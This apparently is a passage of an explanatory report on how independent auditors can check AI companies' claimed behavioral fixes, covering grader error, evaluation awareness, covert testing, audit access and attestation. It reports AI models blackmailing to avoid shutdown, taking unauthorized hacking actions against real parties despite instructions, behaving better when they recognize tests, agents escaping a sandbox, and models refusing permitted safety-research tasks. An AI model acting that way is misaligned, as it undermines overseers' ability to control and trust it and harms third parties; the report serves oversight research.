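Most training doses had only one training run, and readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between servers. The test for harmful requests was much less sensitive than the others, and in typical comparisons it could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. The prompts also looked like test questions, so the results might not hold for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

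### When an AI grader's errors cancel

A test with thousands of answers usually needs an AI grader. Kaplan argues that the grader needn't be perfect, because errors that are the same before and after a change cancel in the comparison. This is partly true. Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and a fix reduces the true failure rate from 10% to 3.5%. The grader will flag:

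before: 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%

after: 0.80 × 3.5% + 0.05 × 96.5% = 7.6%

The measured change is in the right direction but smaller than the true one. A true reduction of 65% appears as 39% because most of the remaining flagged answers are false alarms.

The errors don't cancel if the fix changes how well the grader works. Suppose a company trains its model to end every answer with a hotline number, and this makes the grader miss half of the bad answers instead of a fifth. If the model still fails 10% of the time, the flagged share will fall from 12.5% to 9.5%, and the problem will appear to have shrunk by about a quarter. Kaplan's null test wouldn't detect this, because it compares two samples from the same model.

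*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison where such errors reversed the result. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two AI graders scored Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen, with 95% intervals that excluded zero, because both were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Two versions of one model probably differ less in style than these models, which come from different companies, but a behavioral fix often changes style on purpose.

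*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses a sample of answers graded by both humans and the AI:

true failure rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad answers caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example above, this gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%, which is the true rate. The correction is reliable only if the error rates apply to the version being graded. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the first grader's estimate got worse, going from 12.7 points behind to 33 points behind. A different correction method, with separate human-graded samples for each model, got the direction right but overstated the gap.

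Separate samples require a lot of labeling after a successful fix because few bad answers remain. Humans need to label roughly 60 bad answers to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share that a grader catches. At a failure rate of 3.5%, a random sample would need about 1,700 answers to contain that many.

For a common failure, testers can avoid the problem by having humans grade everything, since 230 prompts per version produce only 460 answers. Rare failures are harder to test. If the true rate falls from 1% to 0.35%, the same grader will flag 5.8% of answers before and 5.3% after, and the tester will need about 34,000 prompts per version instead of 2,500. It takes less work to remove the false alarms by having humans recheck every flagged answer, about 140 per version in a test of 2,500 prompts. The grader will still miss some bad answers, but if it misses the same share in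 both versions, the percentage reduction will be correct. Humans can check that assumption by also grading a random sample of the unflagged answers from each version.

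## Can a fix pass the tests without solving the problem?

A large, carefully graded test shows how a new version behaves only on the prompts, accounts and interface that the tester used, so the problem can persist elsewhere. The model can pass because the company trained it on cases too similar to the test, because it detects that it is being tested, or because the company treats testers better than other users. A fix can also work as announced but do damage that the test doesn't measure.

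### Fixes that work only on familiar cases

Models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested narrow fixes while trying to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. The test gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and the model took them 22% of the time.

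Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and resisted. This helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values worked much better, as did ordinary chats in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Bad behavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
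| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons for resisting | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two models look equally good on this test. On a broader automated audit, which covered situations unlike the test, the model trained to give advice behaved best. Training on dilemmas similar to the test's did not reduce bad behavior on the audit.

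Anthropic had already released a model with the narrower kind of fix. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider who reran the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 would have confirmed the fix without finding this other misbehavior.

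Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of bad behavior was 19% instead of about 1%, so the quality of the explanations mattered a lot. But Anthropic designed the training, the test and the audit, and experimented mainly on its small and mid-sized models, so other companies might get different results.

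A fix that works in one setting can also fail in another. Kutasov and colleagues largely blame Claude 4's failures as an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) on its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) produced a similar pattern experimentally in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then began attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Standard safety training on chats made it behave well in chat-style tests, but the bad behavior persisted in agent tasks. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly."

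Asking a model about a behavior is an even weaker test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during a UK AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

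UK AISI then replayed the most serious case in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that going ahead would cause harm and was out of bounds, so it would have scored well on a questionnaire. But when it resumed the task, it went ahead in every run they observed, even with all 16. After they added an explicit instruction not to go ahead, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

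Auditors can check whether a fix is narrow by testing it on prompts that differ to varying degrees from the examples the company probably used. For a fix for flattery, the most similar prompts would reword familiar questions, and less similar ones would cover other subjects, long conversations and agent tasks. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 5% on the reworded questions but only to 35% in long conversations, the company has reduced flattery but not fixed it in general. Held-out prompts don't reveal this if they all resemble the original set.

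How broad the tests should be depends on what the company promised. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting around a refusal. A company that promises to stop its chatbot from encouraging delusions is making a much broader claim.

Companies tend to add tests for failures they have already seen. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehavior as severe as what occurred in several recent hacking incidents, and it added tests for that behavior. One gives the model a hacking exercise that it can't solve within the rules. This test should catch a recurrence, but outsiders will learn more by testing whether the model breaks rules in other kinds of work.

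Outsiders should also repeat the distant tests whenever the company replaces the model, even if it reuses the same corrective training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical final training and found that the models could adopt different values depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had seen earlier.

### When the model recognizes the test

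Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. This makes one of the largest apparent improvements of 2026 hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each one took the most serious kind of unauthorized action. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while three newer Claude models did so in 1% (Opus 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) and 0% (Opus 5.5).

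These numbers are consistent with a successful fix, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the fall to better alignment, meaning how well a model acts as its developers intend. The newer models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the exercise might be an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have become better behaved or just better at recognizing tests.

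A simple calculation shows how the second explanation would work. If a model recognizes a share r of the tests, its measured failure rate is:

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model fails 60% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If a new version recognizes 90% of the tests, its measured failure rate will be 6%, even though its behavior in real use hasn't changed. For a rate of 1%, it would have to recognize about 98% of them. The newer Claude models would therefore have to recognize almost every test for recognition to explain their whole improvement.

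A fix can pass the tests without solving the problem, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. When asked afterward what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 said 45% of the time that it was at least partly an alignment test, although it had rarely mentioned this while working. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its released models and suggested that improved training was responsible. The decrease could be due partly to better training and partly to models recognizing the tests.

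Some models suspect instead that their surroundings are fake, which can make them behave worse, since nobody gets hurt in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and it took the most serious action in 32%, so it might take that action less often in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence, partly because a model can mistake a real setting for a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 maintained that real people were simulated.

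#### How much does recognition change behavior?

In several experiments, models have looked safer than they are because they recognized that they were being tested. Bharadwaj summarizes work by the research company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their safety scores. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress talk of being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. The same model almost never committed blackmail on Anthropic's test, so its score there may have had two sources of error.

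Other models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. UK AISI found this with Kimi K2.5, which was about as likely to choose blackmail in a fictional scenario in both cases.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's written remarks about being tested affect its refusals. They found 5,000 small components of the open model QwQ-32B whose activity changed when its reasoning mentioned a test, and held them at their usual level. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in runs where it would not have mentioned a test anyway, and the missing remarks explained only 4 to 10% of the decrease. About half of the decrease came from a direct effect of the same components on refusal.

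The remark "this is a test" therefore had little effect by itself, so an auditor can't correct a safety score by discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test. Recognizing tests could still be harmful, because the components involved in it also helped produce refusals.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, showed the same problem with a harmless behavior. They trained models to add a certain kind of label to computer code more often during tests than in ordinary use. One model still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests after they removed every detected mention of testing from its reasoning. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points.

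Recognizing a test can lower a model's safety score as well as raise it, depending on how the model classifies the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of its limits.

#### Making tests harder to recognize

Replaying real conversations is the most promising countermeasure so far. OpenAI takes past conversations and has a new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. For behaviors whose frequency changed by at least half between versions of ChatGPT's model, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared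 with 54% for difficult hand-picked prompts and 50% for random guessing.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether published chat records could take their place. An auditor can also collect conversations from volunteers, remove personal details, and replay them on the old and new versions of the model. This should work well for a problem like flattery, which turns up in everyday chats. It is harder for rare crises, because few volunteers will have had one and shared the record.

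Auditors who can read a model's full reasoning, as UK AISI could, should report each version's failure rate and how often its reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested. If failures fall while these mentions stay constant, the fix becomes a more likely explanation, though the new version could still be recognizing tests more often without mentioning it. If the mentions are very common, the results may not be worth interpreting. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

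### When the company recognizes the tester

Volkswagen passed emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests from signs such as steering, speed and the length of the drive. The software ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015.

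In December 2014, Volkswagen announced a recall to fix the high emissions that researchers had measured on the road that year. California's regulator tested the repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited benefit. Volkswagen admitted to cheating on emissions tests after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators succeeded because they tested the fix under ordinary driving conditions and could withhold an approval the company needed.

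A chatbot company could do the same more easily, since it knows which account sends each message. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of the time, but the company routes every request from a known auditor to a safer model. The auditor will see almost no failures, whether they send 100 prompts or 100,000, because none of the answers come from the system other people use.

A company could also cheat without knowing who the auditor is, by giving good answers to the questions it expects in an audit and different answers to the rest. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions works better than random sampling for estimating properties such as equal treatment of two groups. Auditors can normally use one answer to help predict the answers to similar questions, but a very flexible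 model can answer the audited question well and a similar one badly. The proof concerns simpler systems than chatbots, but large language models are also very flexible, so auditors have good reason to draw prompts at random from a large private collection.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Bourrée et al., 2025) showed that a company can easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset. An auditor with private information about what the answers should be can limit how much bad behavior the company hides. Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed comparing an API's answers with those on the public website, since a company that manipulates only the API will give inconsistent answers. This comparison works less well for chatbots, whose APIs and apps often differ for innocent reasons.

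Nobody has publicly shown that an AI lab gave auditors safer answers than other users to pass a safety test. In the closest known case, in April 2025, Meta entered one version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a popularity ranking where users vote for the answer they prefer, and released a different version to the public. Meta had labeled its entry experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Companies can treat users differently, as ChatGPT's teen mode and the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 show. A provider could also single out requests from a monitor that checks for unannounced changes.

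#### Testing through covert accounts

An auditor can check for special treatment by sending the same prompts from accounts the lab knows belong to the auditor and from covert accounts that look like ordinary users'. About 230 prompts from each group are usually enough to distinguish a failure rate of 3.5% from one of 10%. Because companies experiment on some accounts, the auditor should use several accounts in each group, assign prompts to them at random, and compare the covert accounts with one another to see how much results vary without special treatment.

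The prompts have to be as inconspicuous as the accounts, because a company could recognize a published test no matter which account sent it. A company can also identify testers by their accounts. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials posing as riders and show them a fake version of its app. The clues included payment cards linked to police credit unions.

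Covert testing has ethical limits, especially when real people may respond. An auditor who pretends to be planning to harm others could waste the time of OpenAI's human reviewers, and of the police if the reviewers refer the case to them as an imminent threat. Tests of image generators need consent from the people in the photographs. In Reuters' test of Grok, those people were the reporters themselves. Some tests are illegal whatever their purpose. In many countries, a researcher who generates sexual images of children to check a safeguard commits a crime.

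A covert account may also break the provider's terms. OpenAI requires accurate information at registration, so an adult tester who registers as a 13-year-old violates the contract. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court concluded that researchers do not commit a crime under the main federal hacking law merely by breaking a consumer website's terms, for instance by creating fictitious accounts. The company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

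Auditors can reduce these problems by getting approval from an ethics board, using no more accounts than the comparison needs, and giving a sealed list of the accounts to a third party before the test. Afterward, they can disclose the accounts so the company can check the results and remove the test conversations from its statistics.

### When the fix causes a different problem

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured both the benefit of a fix and its effect on refusals. Anthropic had added filters to Claude to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In automated tests, the filters cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

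This was a good trade if the estimate is right, but 0.38% would still mean 3,800 additional refusals in every million conversations. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Outsiders would struggle to detect a side effect that small. If a chatbot refused 1% of ordinary requests before a fix and 1.38% afterward, a tester would need about 13,000 prompts per version for an 80% chance of noticing. A tester would need far fewer prompts if they were harmless but resembled dangerous ones, because unnecessary refusals are concentrated there. If refusals of such prompts rose from 10% to 20%, about 200 prompts per version would be enough. The result would show whether the fix had made the chatbot less useful, but not how often it refuses ordinary users.

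A fix can also stop a harm in one part of a product but not another. X's curbs on Grok's public posts, for example, left the harm in the private chatbot. Answers on related topics can also get worse, as hotline referrals for depression did after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Before testing a fix, an auditor should list the related topics and the ways of accessing the model where the behavior could continue or get worse, and set aside enough prompts to judge each one separately.

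Refusals can hide the behavior that a test is meant to measure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research. A model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so the result is weaker evidence about those two models than about a model that did the work.

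## What access would let an independent auditor check a fix?

An outside tester can't see how often a chatbot fails in other people's conversations, or which model wrote the replies. Only the company has those records, so an auditor needs its cooperation to check every part of a claimed fix. How much access the company must give depends on which part of the claim is in doubt.

Auditors usually classify access by how much of a model they can inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers), gray-box access (partial views, such as the model's written reasoning or token probabilities) and white-box access (the weights and all internal activity). It lists logs, training data and company documents separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Logs matter more than weights for checking a fix, because the company's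 claim is about a product and the people who use it.

Terms for levels of access, such as "grey-box", aren't standardized. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means serving logs, the system prompts in force and records of tool use, with no view into the model. An auditor negotiating "grey-box access" should therefore list the records they want.

### What each kind of access can settle

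| Access | Was it released? | Did everyone get it? | Is the behavior rarer? | Did anything else get worse? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts | Probably, if answers change on the right date | No | On test prompts, with saved answers from before | On test prompts, with saved answers from before | If the auditor repeats the test |
| Research API that matches the app | Same | No | Same, with many more prompts | Same, with many more prompts | Same |
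| Old and new versions side by side | No | No | On test prompts | On test prompts | No |
| Component settings and deployment logs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reveals later changes, but not their effects |
| Samples of real conversations | Partly | Partly | In real use | In real use, if the sample includes ordinary conversations | If sampling continues |
| Internal tests and results | No | No | On the company's prompts | On the company's prompts | If the company repeats the tests |
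| Model weights | No | No | On test prompts | On test prompts | No |

Deployment logs and samples of real conversations together cover all five claims, and neither requires the auditor to see the weights.

An auditor with ordinary accounts can test what users see, but only slowly. A research API would let the auditor send prompts by software, and it would need to apply the same system prompt, router and filters as the app. The company would also have to relax its usual limits on the number of requests, because those limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The auditor should send some of the same prompts through covert app accounts to confirm that the research API behaves like the app.

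Access to the old and new versions side by side would give an auditor the missing baseline. OpenAI could probably have provided this for the October 2025 update. It wrote that it had run its new tests on the August version retrospectively, and it published more scores for that version in November, so it probably still had a working copy. A company could give auditors an old version for a few months without offering it to the public, which would keep vulnerable users away from it.

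If a fix has several parts, as OpenAI's did for self-harm, the auditor also needs to switch each part on and off separately. Suppose the rate of undesired responses fell from 10% to 3.5%, and the new model with the old safeguards had a rate of 6%. Retraining alone would then have achieved 4 points of the 6.5-point reduction.

With access to OpenAI's internal tests, an auditor could check whether the scores rose as much as OpenAI reported and whether the company left out tests with worse results. But the scores would still come from deliberately difficult conversations.

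Access to the weights helps most when the auditor suspects the developer of cheating. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors, varying how many answers each one saw, how large it was, and how much of the audited model's internals it could see. More answers and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups, which is statistically similar to estimating a failure rate. In another task, the developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive for detecting this.

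Those two experiments used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. In a third experiment, on detecting lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could negotiate with companies, accepting less access to the model in exchange for more queries or computing power. An auditor checking a fix should usually accept that trade.

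### Was gpt-5-oct-3 served to everyone?

Even a complete rollout would not have sent every ChatGPT message to gpt-5-oct-3. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the router switches models one message at a time and only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). One person could get answers from several models in a single conversation, so the auditor has to count messages instead of accounts. The auditor first has to define which messages should have gone to the new version, which would be those sent to the default model after the rollout ended, except any the router sent elsewhere.

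A deployment log could establish whether the fix shipped if it recorded, for each message, the time, subscription plan, region, app, model version, router decision, and versions of the system prompt and filters. It wouldn't need the text of the message. The auditor could then calculate what share of eligible messages gpt-5-oct-3 answered each day, for every plan and region, and see when that share reached 100%, if it ever did.

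The auditor would still have to check the log, for example by sending 300 messages from covert accounts, noting the times, and looking for them in the log afterward. If all 300 appear with the right details, the log is probably missing no more than about 1% of such messages. The auditor could also check that the label "gpt-5-oct-3" refers to the model OpenAI evaluated. This would mean comparing the covert accounts' answers with those of a reference copy running under the same instructions, using a statistical test such as Model Equality Testing. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar comparison to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one.

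### Did undesired responses fall by 65 to 80%?

Even an auditor with access to ChatGPT's conversations and OpenAI's definition of an undesired response would have trouble finding the relevant conversations.

By OpenAI's estimate, about 100 in every million messages answered by the August version would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector catches 80 of those and wrongly flags one ordinary message in a thousand, it will flag about 1,080 messages per million, only 80 of them relevant. At that rate, clinicians would have to read roughly 3,100 flagged messages to find 230 relevant ones, enough to detect a 65% reduction from a failure rate of 10%. They would have to do the same for the October version, without knowing which version wrote which answer.

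Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages wouldn't reveal what the detector missed, because the 20 missed cases are scattered among nearly a million others. The auditor could instead have testers write similar conversations from covert accounts and count how many the detector flags, though real distress may be harder to recognize than the testers' imitations. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Even a successful audit would therefore verify the reduction only for conversations the detector can recognize.

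A fall in the rate also wouldn't prove that retraining caused it, since people may have used ChatGPT differently in October than in August. To test this, the auditor could replay the same August conversations on both versions. If undesired replies fell by 65% in live traffic and 60% in the replay, retraining would explain most of the improvement. If they fell by only 20% in the replay, the auditor would have to look for another cause, such as the router or a change in who was using the app.

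The clinicians could do this work inside OpenAI's systems, on conversations with names and other identifying details removed, and take away only the counts.

### Proving which model is running

Logs are enough if the auditor trusts the company to keep them honestly. Three technical methods reduce the need for that trust.

#### Published hashes

A company can compute a hash of its model's weight files and publish it when it announces a fix. An auditor who later gets supervised access to the files can recalculate the hash and compare the two. Hashing is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a computer that hashes two gigabytes a second would finish in about 17 minutes. The company can also hash its system prompt and filter settings.

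An auditor can't tell from a published hash which files a server has loaded, and the same is true of the hashes that Replicate uses to identify versions. A company could publish the hash of the corrected model while still serving users the old model.

#### Attestation

Attestation links the hash to a running server:

1. The server hashes the software and the weights as it loads them into protected memory.
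2. The auditor sends a random number. The hardware signs this number together with the hash, using a secret key built into the chip.
3. The auditor checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with the published one.
4. The auditor sends prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory, so another server can't answer them.

Anthropic and UK AISI have tested related technology on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small models outside live products. Brundage and colleagues write that it must become significantly more efficient before it is practical for the leading models. They estimate that audits with continuous access and specialized technical verification could cost several million dollars a year, but don't give a separate figure for attestation.

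Attestation proves what one server loaded. To show that all users got the fix, the company would have to use attestation on every server, or the app would have to check the signature each time it connected. Attestation doesn't cover a router or filter running elsewhere, and it proves nothing if someone has extracted the chip's secret key.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which is much like a hash. It then runs the model on the auditor's prompt, records the result of every layer, and produces a proof that each result follows from the previous one and the committed weights. The auditor checks the proof and compares the commitment with the model's announced identity, a step that *NanoZK* (2026) describes in its protocol.

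Producing the proof takes the most computation. The table gives figures for two small open models from 2023, taken from *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). A pass is one run of the text through the model.

| Method | Model | Company's time | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose proof system | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 44 minutes per token | – |
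| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6.5 minutes per pass | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes per pass, plus 16 for the commitment | – |
| Lightweight sampled check | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 6 milliseconds, plus a tiny amount per value revealed | 0.01 seconds |

*DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs to cover a 2,000-token answer. That is probably too pessimistic for an audit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that a company can compute the commitment to its weights once and reuse it. A model can also process a finished answer in a single pass. But if proving time grows in proportion to model size, proving one pass through a trillion-parameter model would still take about 17 hours, and proving 230 answers would take a single machine more than five months. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable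 Inference of Models* (2025) presents a system designed for models as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The size of the proof and the time to check it stay constant, which helps the auditor, but the company still has to produce the proof.

The lightweight method is fast because the auditor checks only selected paths through the network. Its guarantee is weaker because each check covers a small part of the calculation, and the company reveals the weights along those paths. The method's proof is also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

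*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) identifies a gap in these proofs. A proof shows only that some set of private weights produces the given output, so a dishonest company could use trivial weights that need hardly any computing and still produce a valid proof. The defense is to make the company commit to its weights before it sees the prompts, and to test that same model thoroughly.

None of these methods tests the model's behavior. A proof that gpt-5-oct-3 wrote an answer would be just as valid if the answer encouraged a delusion. For most fixes, a deployment log and a few hundred covert test messages would be a better use of money than cryptography. Cryptography is worthwhile when the auditor thinks the company might falsify its records.

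### What auditors get today

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading AI companies. Brundage's co-authors include Adler, who had told OpenAI to "prove it," and employees of several organizations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more auditing. The final column applies the levels to a behavioral fix.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 | What it could show about a fix |
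|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, filters the auditor can switch off, a few documents | Now | Whether the new version does better on the auditor's tests |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of internals, sample logs, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 | Also whether the company deployed the version it tested |
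| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Weights, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Also whether later changes undid the fix |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, attestation, surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027 | All of this, even if the company tries to deceive the auditor |

The prices are very uncertain and cover a company's safety and security broadly. Checking one fix should cost much less.

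Most evaluators had far less access than AAL-1 at the end of 2025. They typically used the same API as everyone else, and the few who got a model before its release rarely had it for more than a few weeks. They seldom saw training data or internal documents. Companies updated models during evaluations and substituted weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. They often declined to rule out training on an evaluator's prompts, which could ruin a held-out set after one use.

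Access depends on what a company is willing to give. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In another case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

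The same month, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't reveal dangers that arise earlier, during training and internal use. This argument applies less to a behavioral fix, because the finished model is what needs testing, but an embedded evaluator would still be useful for reading deployment logs and live conversations. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims, which would suit a claim like "65% fewer undesired responses."

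On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise. Apollo Research gets six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI says that the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they aren't designed to check whether a fix reached ChatGPT's users.

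Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may report the refusal. That right would be valuable in an audit of a fix, because the auditor could ask OpenAI to attest that the rollout was complete by a certain date and then tell readers whether OpenAI attested or refused.

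### Legal protection, payment and the choice of auditor

For auditors who have no agreement with the company, Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbor, a rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they meet set conditions. Testers would have to disclose problems responsibly, refrain from taking or misusing sensitive information, and obey other laws. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Companies could offer much of this protection in their terms of service without waiting for legislation.

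The proposal protects testing under "disclosed rules of engagement," but covert accounts are useful for checking a fix only if the company doesn't know about them. A workable version would let testers publish their methods but keep the list of accounts sealed until the test is over.

An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to go easy on it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. An evaluator could meet these conditions and still hope to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues discuss having insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a regulator-run fund pay instead, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence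 about which works best. They wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI still chose their reviewers.

Goodfire's findings under its agreement with OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The arrangement may be a good way to improve OpenAI's models, but the public would have little reason to rely on it to check OpenAI's claims. A levy paid into a common fund, with an outside body assigning the auditor, would make for a more credible check.

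### The companies' objections

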